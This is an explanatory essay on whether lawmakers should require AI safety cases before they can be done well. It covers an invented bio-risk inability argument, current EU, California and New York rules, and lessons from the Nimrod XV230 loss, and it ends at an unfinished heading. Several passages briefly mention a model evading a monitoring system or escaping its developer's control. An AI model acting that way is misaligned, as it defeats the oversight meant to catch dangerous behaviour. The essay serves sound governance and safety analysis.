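# Requiring AI safety cases early: whether weak first attempts build the capacity to write and judge them

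## What a safety case is and what frontier AI developers must file today

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to build a plant or put a vehicle into service. Since about 2024, researchers and governments have proposed the same practice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have included safety cases in their safety policies. An early and much-cited proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It conceded that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of markedly more capable systems. People now disagree about whether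 lawmakers should require safety cases anyway, knowing that the first will be weak, or hold off.

Safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport had largely meant following design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made companies think hard about the whole system. Safety cases instead require the company to explain why its system is safe. They have since spread, but Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether they work. They find that practitioners mostly view safety cases favourably, but also note a long-standing complaint that they produce false assurance, meaning confidence that rests on a document rather than on adequate evidence.

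### Four parts, three roles

A safety case has four parts. The scope specifies the model version, users, access channel and active safeguards for which the argument holds. The objectives set out what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, for instance that the yearly probability of a given disaster stays below some figure. The arguments are claims that together imply the developer has met the objectives. The evidence supports those claims and can include test results, expert reports and forecasts. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

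The developer writes the safety case, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it. The reviewer may work in government, at an outside auditor or on a separate team inside the company. A decision-maker, typically a board of directors or a regulator, then acts on the safety case. Sometimes a regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker.

Several more familiar documents resemble a safety case but differ from it in ways that matter for reading the law. A completed checklist shows that the developer ran certain tests, but not whether they were the right tests or whether passing them means much. A system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model, describes the model, its test results and its safeguards. It may contain most of the evidence a safety case needs, but readers have to work out for themselves why that evidence shows the model is safe. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that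 names the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the thresholds at which it will add protections. A safety case covers one model in one setting. It can use the framework's thresholds, but Buhl and colleagues say it must then justify them by explaining why a model that stays below them is safe enough to release.

### An inability argument, and five ways to spoil it

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause a particular harm. In an invented example, a company has trained a model called Larch and wants to offer it to anyone who opens an account, through a chat service and a programming interface. One part of its safety case deals with biological weapons.

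| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** until 30 June 2027, offering Larch in this way adds less than one in a million per year to the probability that someone causes a biological release killing 1,000 people or more. | The three sub-claims, taken together |
| **Sub-claim 1:** what stops people without training is hands-on laboratory work, so help with anything else makes little difference. | A study of the routes to such a release by six outside biosecurity specialists, with their disagreements recorded |
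| **Sub-claim 2:** Larch raises the success rate of untrained people at that work by less than 10 percentage points over web search. | A trial of 60 volunteers on harmless stand-in procedures, using a version of Larch that does not refuse requests: 4 of 30 succeed with Larch, 3 of 30 with web search |
| **Sub-claim 3:** better prompting, added tools or further training will not carry Larch past that line before 30 June 2027. | Tests after extra training, and a forecast based on how much earlier models improved after release |

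The table has the right shape, and a reviewer can argue with every line of it. It is also easy to ruin.

If the top claim said only that Larch poses no serious risk of misuse, the harm would be undefined and no test result could contradict the claim. The level of harm chosen also matters. The illustrative case in Buhl and colleagues treats a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable, while California's law on frontier AI counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A release that killed 200 people would meet California's definition but fall outside the Larch case.

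The threshold of 10 percentage points needs justification. To get from that figure to one in a million, the company would have to estimate how many people try in a year, how often laboratory work is what defeats them, and how deadly a success would be. Without those estimates, the threshold is arbitrary. The trial also does not show that Larch stays under it. The measured gain over web search is about 3 points, but with groups of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13 points worse to 20 points better. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-off measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound on its capabilities, and OpenAI reports having treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. The inability argument no longer works for such a model, so its developer has to argue that safeguards hold or that the model will not use its capabilities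 to do harm.

A missing route to harm is harder to spot, because nothing in the document looks wrong. The Larch case covers only untrained people. It does not address a trained microbiologist whom Larch saves six months of work, or a thief who copies the model and retrains it. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, meaning a specific possibility that would undermine a claim if it were true. The defeaters here would undermine sub-claim 1, and a reviewer who checks only the trial's arithmetic will miss them.

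Even a sound safety case can fail to affect a company's decisions, as it would if the company released Larch in January and finished the case in March. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion. They also criticize AI researchers for mostly describing arguments that a developer assembles once a model exists, based on having looked for trouble and found none. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with flight tests as one step among many. By that standard the Larch case would be weak even with its numbers corrected, because none of its evidence concerns how the company trained the model, such as whether it kept dangerous biology out of the training data.

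Last, the case may have no expiry date. Models change after release, as developers connect them to new tools and users find better ways of prompting them. Buhl and colleagues included a margin in their sketch for one year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus an allowance for further training. After that year, the developer must write a new case. Without a date in the top claim, sub-claim 3 becomes a forecast about all future time, which nobody could support.

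### What the law asks for

As of December 2026, rules in the European Union, California and New York govern what the largest developers must file. None requires a safety case by name, and none requires developers to obtain acceptance, which is a regulator's formal finding that the case is good enough for the activity to go ahead.

The European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the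 Commission's body for overseeing such models. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed. It must also include the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the known limits of the safeguards. The company must update the report if something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

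Judged against the five faults in the Larch case, the code is demanding. It names the risks that every signatory must assess, and signatories must justify their thresholds and say when the reasoning would no longer hold. But it does not require a developer to break its conclusion into claims and tie each claim to its evidence, so the justification may be a few pages of prose beside a large body of results. This could matter a good deal in practice. OpenAI describes its finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, whereas a safety case would require it to set out the separate claims behind that judgment and the evidence for each.

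The larger shortfall is that nobody outside the company has to judge the safety argument before the developer goes ahead. Under the European Commission's text, the developer writes the acceptance criteria, applies them and decides whether to proceed, though outside evaluators may run tests. The AI Office is entitled to the Model Report only by the time the model goes on the market, so the report may arrive on launch day. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version and follow with the full report up to 15 business days later. After launch, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, powers it has had since 2 August 2026. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argued in September 2026 that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the AI Act, which would also leave a gap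 before launch.

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires less about each model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a company-wide safety framework and, before or when they release a new model, a transparency report. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. It can be part of an ordinary system card, and it need not explain why the results show that the model is safe enough or when they will go out of date. For models in internal use, where the European rules are weak, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment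 every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

No California agency approves the documents developers file. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Misleading statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but weak inability argument would probably not break any rule.

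New York's law closely follows California's, but a stronger office oversees it. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must provide the same framework, summaries at release and quarterly summaries on internal use. They need the state's agreement to file the quarterly summaries on a different schedule. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

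Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, so a developer can satisfy the section even if its model is dangerous. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act*, reported in November 2026 that a new research centre at Binghamton University would help the state's AI office review the safety frameworks that companies submit. Those reviews will concern company policies, and developers don't need either body to approve a framework before they release a model.

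No federal statute fills the gap. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, noted in late November 2026 that bills in Congress for independent audits and pre-deployment evaluations had not become law, though Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028.

Some people want to require safety cases now because they expect developers and officials to learn by doing, and expect even weak cases to show which evidence is missing. Others want to wait because they fear that a weak case filed with a regulator will be mistaken for proof of safety and become the accepted standard. A third group thinks companies, auditors and government institutes can build the same skills without a legal duty, through voluntary cases and joint research. A fourth would impose the duty provisionally, with a fixed date or trigger for review and a plan for learning from its use.

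## The view that safety cases should be required now, weak ones included

People who want to require safety cases now think the requirement would build the capacity to write and judge them, though they do not expect the first ones to prove much about any model. They expect officials to learn how to judge safety cases by reviewing them, companies to hire and organise people to write them, and researchers to develop better tests once the documents show which evidence is missing. They also assume that all of this takes years and has to be in place before a company trains a model that could cause a catastrophe.

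### What a weak safety case could set off

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model described earlier, had to send its safety case to a government reviewer. The reviewer would probably see quickly that the company's trial was too small, but it might take her several cases to learn to ask whom the trial left out, such as trained microbiologists. She would need real safety cases to practise on, because the field has no settled methods to put in a manual.

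Practice alone would not be enough. Buhl and colleagues want a reviewer to have expertise in both frontier AI and risk assessment, time to examine each case in depth, powers to demand information, and access to the model. Reviewing cases can build the expertise, but a legislature has to grant the powers and pay for the time. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to pay unusually high salaries to attract people from industry. They also say that safety cases could leave a regulator with less independent expertise. Safety cases let developers choose their own methods, so the regulator may rely on the industry for information, whereas writing specific safety rules would require it to find out which practices are adequate.

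Reviewers would also have few cases to practise on. If six companies each released two covered models a year, reviewers would see a dozen cases, and several would probably repeat arguments from the year before. Buhl and colleagues do see an advantage in only a handful of companies building frontier models, since a regulator could review each case promptly and thoroughly.

The claim about companies is easier to believe, because somebody has to write the document. A developer that has never written a safety case may have no team to write one, no separate team to review it and no system for keeping the evidence. It also has a reason to delay setting these up, since documenting a safety case costs money, and supporting one costs a company with poor risk management a good deal more. A legal duty would impose those costs on its competitors too.

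Legal duties get companies to write documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the EU. But OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and that the new document applied the relevant parts of it. A company can therefore meet such a duty by describing what it already does, without hiring anyone.

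On this view, requiring safety cases encourages research by giving developers a reason to fill gaps in their evidence. Larch's developer, for example, has no estimates to support its threshold of 10 percentage points, and nobody at the company needs them while the threshold doesn't have to be justified. If the company had to write a safety case, the people who want to release the model would have a reason to pay for a study that would supply the estimates.

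The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar argument in its 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI*. Its staff expected that mapping the evidence each safety method would need would help them decide where to direct research. They also saw the wide disagreements among researchers as a reason to begin, because people can criticise a detailed written argument and then run experiments on the disputed points. AISI intended to publish its sketches of safety cases where possible. If a safety case is filed confidentially with the government, only the developer and a few officials can see its gaps, and university researchers can't use them to decide what to study. The argument that safety cases help direct research therefore depends on publishing them, or at least a list of the evidence that developers could not supply.

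### Why the timing matters

The easiest safety cases come first. Buhl and colleagues expect early ones to rely on inability arguments, which claim that a model isn't capable of serious harm. Companies can support these imperfectly with existing tests, but the arguments will fail once models improve enough to cross the capability thresholds. Developers will then have to argue that outside controls would stop the model from doing serious harm, that the model reliably does not do such harm, or that other AI systems have verified that it won't. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these three arguments, and noted that the stakes would be higher by the time anyone relied on them.

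On this reasoning, the best time to practise writing and judging safety cases is while models are too weak for a mistake to matter much. AISI similarly said in 2024 that it was crucial to start well before anyone could write a full safety case for very advanced models. It considered the objection that AI performance might level off before severe risks became possible, but argued that this uncertainty was a reason to prepare for both outcomes.

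It is less clear how well the practice would transfer. AISI said experience with less capable models was "helpful but insufficient" because many details would differ, though it expected many lessons to carry over. A reviewer who has read ten inability arguments will know how to question a forecast or a badly chosen threshold, but will know much less about judging a claim that a monitoring system would catch a model trying to evade it.

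The period of low stakes may also be ending. OpenAI already treats some models as past a threshold, and the first safety case for those models would have to be of the harder kind. This is a reason to require safety cases sooner, but it also makes it less certain that a poor first attempt would do little damage.

### What Buhl and colleagues proposed

Much of this reasoning comes from the October 2024 paper by Buhl, Sett, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who consider whether each obstacle to using safety cases for AI is a reason to wait. According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities both draw on the paper to define a safety case.

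Developers and experts have not agreed on how to write safety cases for AI or on how good one must be. Buhl and colleagues say developers should not wait for agreement, because writing safety cases will probably be essential to working out the methods. They suggest that a first attempt could simply spell out the arguments already implicit in a developer's system cards and safety framework. They also want developers to sketch the argument while planning a training run and use the sketch to find missing safeguards.

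A deeper obstacle is that nobody knows how to show that a model with highly dangerous capabilities is safe. The paper says decision-makers need not wait for a solution here either, since if nobody can write an adequate safety case for a model, nobody should deploy it. On this argument, a weak safety case is useful because its failure shows that the model should not be deployed, but only if somebody reads it and can refuse to go ahead. The paper gives that role to the developer, recommending that it commit to withholding future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review.

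The paper also considers the shortage of capable reviewers. It treats a good review body as one of the most important conditions for using safety cases well, because experience elsewhere shows that errors and confirmation bias otherwise get through. It does not make such a body a precondition, however, arguing that practice in reviewing would help to build the skill. It proposes that companies and regulators set up provisional bodies that mainly give advice and feedback at first and gain the power to decide later. Written guidelines could help reviewers spot common mistakes. A regulator could also commission a "risk case", in which an outside group argues that the system is dangerous, to compare with the developer's account.

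Their proposal for a legal duty, which they describe as a flexible interim measure, comes in a separate discussion of regulation. Regulators could require developers to submit a safety case when they deploy a frontier model, without having the power to penalise developers or restrict deployment. Officials would gain experience of review and learn what the best safety practices look like, which would help them write rules for less advanced models. They could seek stronger powers only if evidence emerged that future models posed serious risks.

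They also say decision-makers should not rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and should be wary of over-relying on them until reviewers have built enough capacity. They suggest that regulators may want to delay using safety cases until they can give developers clear expectations, though any standards will need revising. If the obstacles remain, they say, using safety cases may be inadvisable, because the conclusions could be unreliable and biased and people could rely on them too much.

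The recommendations to governments are milder still. Governments should "encourage" companies to produce and share safety cases, for instance by securing voluntary commitments and setting up a secure way to receive them. In the longer term they could offer feedback. They should also consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with safety requirements. According to the paper, this is more appropriate if AI capabilities are advancing rapidly, basic best practices exist and the regulator can review effectively.

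The view that weak safety cases should be required now goes beyond the position of Buhl and colleagues in two ways. They list compulsory submission as an option for regulators but do not recommend it. They also think regulators have more reason to use safety cases to enforce the law when good practice and capable reviewers exist, whereas supporters of an early requirement expect it to produce both. The two positions are compatible if companies only have to submit a document, but they conflict when an official must use that document to decide whether a company may proceed.

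### Who wants a legal duty

AISI's staff supply many of the premises for the stronger view, but they set out a research programme of joint work with developers and outside groups, advice, and informal attempts to break draft arguments. In the AISI post *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues judge safety cases most useful for now in decisions inside companies, and say that nobody can yet write a full and correct one for a frontier system. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, presents the method as a way to support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary.

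The academic paper *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) argues that developers' safety frameworks should expressly include safety cases, and reports that leading scientists at an international meeting in Venice supported developing them before deployment. When the paper appeared in January 2025, no frontier company had published a safety case.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, makes the argument closest to the reasoning behind a mandate in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024). It responds to people who think safety tests are too immature to justify regulation. The group argues that even if the tests were "no better than junk", that would only make it unreasonable to impose substantive requirements, meaning rules about how safe a model must be. Lawmakers could still impose procedural requirements that oblige companies to analyse their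 models and report the results, and they would need those reports as evidence for later rules.

The group was writing about tests and reports, and its argument applies only partly to safety cases. A report of a poor test gives the government a fact about the test, whereas a poor safety case gives it a document asserting that the model is safe. A mandate for weak safety cases therefore needs some answer to false assurance, which a mandate for test reports mostly does not.

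*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) does propose writing safety cases into law. Companies would first have to notify the government before large training runs. As risks rose, regulators might require a structured case that a planned run was acceptably safe, with outside assessors giving feedback. Eventually, some runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. The duty to make a safety case would apply before training, earlier than under current laws, which concentrate on release. But it would be introduced only as capabilities grew, so the proposal doesn't clearly support requiring safety cases now.

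Legislators have mostly chosen requirements other than safety cases. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026. The bipartisan Frontier Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. It would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators, according to the law firm Baker Botts' note *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

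In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson says the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". As Baker Botts describes the draft, this power is narrow. Only the Department of Commerce could use it, by asking a federal judge to halt a model that could foreseeably, and soon, kill or badly injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government would have to persuade the judge that the model was dangerous, whereas under a safety case regime the developer has to show that its model is safe.

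OpenAI has made the general case for an imperfect first law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that "No first step will be perfect" and that waiting too long was now the greater risk. He asked Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment. He also said developers should have to monitor their models for misbehaviour and demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place, which is one of the claims a safety case would have to support. A large developer can gain from a light early law that replaces a patchwork of state rules, so his support is weak evidence that such a law would be good for safety. But it does show that at least one company that would have to comply accepts the argument against waiting.

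None of these people argues outright that the law should require weak safety cases so that officials and companies can learn from them. To reach that position, one has to combine the Center for AI Policy's argument for imperfect reporting duties, Buhl and colleagues' account of how practice builds capacity, and the view that voluntary practice will come too slowly or cover too few companies.

### Three strengths of requirement

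How much people learn from a law requiring safety cases depends on what the developer must do with the finished document. The law could require the developer to keep it on file, to submit it for comment, or to submit it for acceptance and wait for a decision.

| Requirement | Reviewers learn | Developers hire and organise | Gaps lead to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write and keep** | Only reviewers inside the company | Some, if inspectors can ask for the file | Only at the company |
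| **Submit for comment** | Officials too, if the agency has staff to read and reply | More, because outsiders will question the work | Across companies, if the agency publishes what is missing |
| **Submit for acceptance** | Officials too, while making binding decisions | Most, because the release date depends on it | Most, for evidence the regulator insists on |

A duty to write and keep a safety case costs the government little. It could still change how a company behaves if someone might one day ask for the file. If Larch caused harm, for example, a court could compare what the developer wrote before release with what it did. Buhl and colleagues similarly mention that a regulator could look back at a safety case to assess whether a developer was negligent. But officials would learn nothing from the duty until they read the file, and a company that expected nobody to look could have one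 junior employee write it.

Submission for comment starts all three effects and most closely fits the interim measure in the 2024 paper. An agency that receives safety cases from several developers can see things no single company can, for instance that all of them lack evidence on how much a model improves when users add new tools. The comments are as necessary as the submission, because officials who file documents unread gain no skill, and a developer that never hears back has little reason to do better next time. The European code of practice already provides for submission through its Model Report, but doesn't oblige the AI Office to comment before release.

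Requiring a regulator to accept a safety case before release gives a company the strongest reason to build a good team, because a poor document could delay its product. It also puts the most pressure on officials, who would have to defend each decision. Nuclear and offshore regulators approve safety cases before they license a facility, and their early experience is the main evidence on whether officials can learn this way. The difficulty for AI is that a weak safety case, by definition, does not justify the decision that depends on it. A regulator who rejected every weak case would stop most releases, and few legislatures are likely to let a new agency do that. If she accepted weak cases, the government would be endorsing arguments she had reason to doubt.

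Anyone who wants to require safety cases now, but expects them to be weak, has good reason to start by requiring only that they be submitted for comment, and to require that they be accepted later. Buhl and colleagues suggest the same order, proposing review bodies that advise at first and make decisions later. They would give regulators stronger powers only if there is evidence that future models pose serious risks, but they do not set a threshold for that evidence or name the body that would judge it.

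## The view that early safety case requirements would do harm

Opponents of an early requirement expect that writing weak safety cases would make the writers worse at noticing danger, reassure readers who ought to worry, and use up the time of the few people who know how to make models safer. Some also think developers won't be able to write convincing cases for the most dangerous systems in time and will release those systems anyway. Officials and companies would then spend the early years learning to accept unconvincing cases.

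### Writers who set out to prove safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the best-known criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. This could distort the safety case for Larch, the invented model described earlier, without anyone lying. An employee who has to support the claim that Larch adds less than 10 percentage points to untrained people's success in the laboratory will cite the trial's gain of about 3 points. A colleague assigned to find out how Larch could hurt people would notice that the trial was too small to rule out a gain of nearly 20 points, and would ask for a bigger one.

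In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Chris Hobbs went further than Leveson, writing that researchers had shown an unbiased safety case to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has applied the point to AI. He expects writing safety cases to harm researchers' thinking, because they have to argue that a model is safe.

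Defenders of safety cases concede part of this. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), three safety case researchers at the University of York, reject some criticisms, such as the charge that companies only write safety cases at the end of development. But they count confirmation bias among the credible ones. SCSC's professional guidance, *Assurance Case Guidance*, also treats it as a real problem, and its first topic paper is on avoiding bias. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt has found a fault in how AI researchers use safety cases, and that established practice avoids it by collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That may be true of good safety cases, but an early requirement would mostly produce weak ones.

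A better reply is that the bias exists with or without a safety case. Larch's developer wants to release it, so the employee who writes its system card is under the same pressure as the one who writes its safety case. The safety case at least gives an outsider separate claims to challenge. Writing one can also help the writer. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early and influential paper on AI safety cases, says that working on them improved his thinking, for instance about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur after release. But Clymer was a researcher exploring a problem, and an employee with a launch date may not get the same benefit.

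There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases make the bias worse. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor said he saw no systematic difference between assessments under safety case rules and those in civil aerospace. He knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems. This is one engineer's impression, but it suggests that the quality of the assessors may matter more than the kind of document.

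### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Much of the fear of false assurance comes from one accident. On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling. Within a minute, the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot reported that the aircraft had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

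The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay near the wing and touched a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over two decades as engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the system to feed a cooling unit in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

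The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. Work on it began in April 2001, and regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. It was finished in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The project therefore had a writer, a customer who could refuse the work, and an outside reviewer.

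All of them failed. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included the fire risk from the duct (Hazard H73). At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

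The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge of the project, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and signed off the work. It later graded the risks that BAE Systems had left open and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest the hazard analysis had rated an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have rated it higher. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off without reading any of the reports.

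In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had played no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The safety case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay, although fuel pipes ran close to the hot duct.

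The reviewers missed this largely because they assumed that Nimrods, which had flown for 30 years, were "safe anyway", so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. They kept that assumption even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete. They were also under heavy pressure to save money, since the defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

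### Would practice have helped?

A supporter of early requirements could blame this on inexperience. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that the regulations dated only from 2002. A team that had handled several safety cases might have asked how many hazards were still open, and the answer alone would have exposed the state of BAE Systems' work. Haddon-Cave also cites a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a York researcher, who warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge one. Practice could teach people to challenge them.

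But several of the failures had little to do with skill. An adviser doesn't need experience of safety cases to know that a report should be read before it is approved. Experience had not prevented similar faults on the railways, either. Haddon-Cave points to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported several years before the Nimrod was lost. Railway operators had been producing safety cases for years by then, but Cullen heard that they relied on consultants to write them, did so mainly to satisfy the regulations, and had auditors who followed paper trails without asking whether the case itself was adequate.

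The complacency also came partly from long experience, though of flying the Nimrod and not of reviewing safety cases. Practising on AI safety cases while the stakes are low could have a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts Larch's inability argument. Very few people try to release a biological weapon, so she will probably never learn that she was wrong. After five years of weak cases and no catastrophe, she might reasonably trust her judgement, much as the Nimrod's reviewers trusted the aircraft.

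Practice is therefore likely to help only if reviewers learn of their mistakes by some means other than an accident. A second team could try to find flaws in each case after the first team approves it, or outsiders could review it independently, as they have begun to do with a Google DeepMind safety case. Without such checks, repetition could make reviewers quicker and more confident but no better.

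The Nimrod safety case's main fault was that it missed the best chance to find the danger, though it also gave people a false sense of security. The aircraft had been flying with the dangerous design long before anyone wrote the safety case, and the ministry would presumably have kept it in service without one. Haddon-Cave's review lists the outsourced safety case as one of seven factors in the crash. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes further, saying the review named safety cases among the main causes.

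The harm could be greater for AI if a regulator had to accept a safety case before release, because an unsound one could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If developers only had to submit cases for comment, the model would be released either way, and the damage would come from people trusting it more because the government had its safety case on file. Officials could reduce this damage by publishing their objections alongside the case, but a developer could still tell customers it had complied with the law, and most customers would not read the objections.

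Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used, and recommended that the ministry keep them but make them shorter and write them in-house with help from front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues say the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. They also note that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, whereas the paper Clymer co-wrote suggests reviewing the two together.

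### Who writes the document, and what else they could be doing

Safety cases take staff time as well as money. Suppose 40 people at Larch's developer work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. If each safety case occupies six of them for three months, and the company releases two models a year, the cases take 36 of the team's 480 working months a year, or 7.5%. That is acceptable if the cases improve decisions, but a serious loss if those six people would otherwise have found a better safeguard. Even Clymer, who favours safety cases, has said that publishing one is currently more work than it is worth, and that ordinary safety research inside a company would be more useful.

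Supporters answer that much of this work is safety research. If the team runs a larger trial of Larch because the safety case exposed the weakness of the first, it learns something about the model. Effort is wasted when it produces no new knowledge, as when a team rewrites test results to fit a template or adds pages so the document looks thorough. Haddon-Cave found a lot of this in the military, where consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices. He recommended making each case short and proportionate to the risk.

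A good safety case needs time from the people who understand the system best, and at an AI developer their time is also the scarcest. Hiring outsiders to write it would spare the company's researchers, but the outsiders would know less about the model, which was one of the problems with the Nimrod safety case. A requirement could give companies a reason to hire more people who can do this work, though new staff would take time to train.

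Habli, Alexander and Hawkins used the research on safety cases in general to try to answer whether the effort would do more good elsewhere. They found very little serious work on the question and called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main review they discuss, from 2017, drew on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Reports from large projects that had used safety cases successfully were little more than detailed anecdotes. The researchers also name a credible alternative, which is to write detailed standards for each field and make companies follow them.

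The researchers explain that better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish safety cases or share data, and no manager is likely to pay to assure the same system twice just to compare methods. Most other safety practices lack good evidence for similar reasons. The researchers therefore do not conclude that safety cases fail, but they warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence. Their admission that the evidence is weak carries some weight because they work on safety cases themselves. Buhl and colleagues found no better evidence in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues base their 2026 argument mainly on established methods and a worked example.

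The critics have no better data. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil exploration and production, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so a comparison with safer industries can't show what safety cases contributed. The Nimrod is also an unrepresentative example, because investigators study safety cases that fail. If an engineer found a leaking pipe while writing a safety case and had it replaced, there would be no accident and so no public inquiry.

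### Greenblatt's argument about the most dangerous systems

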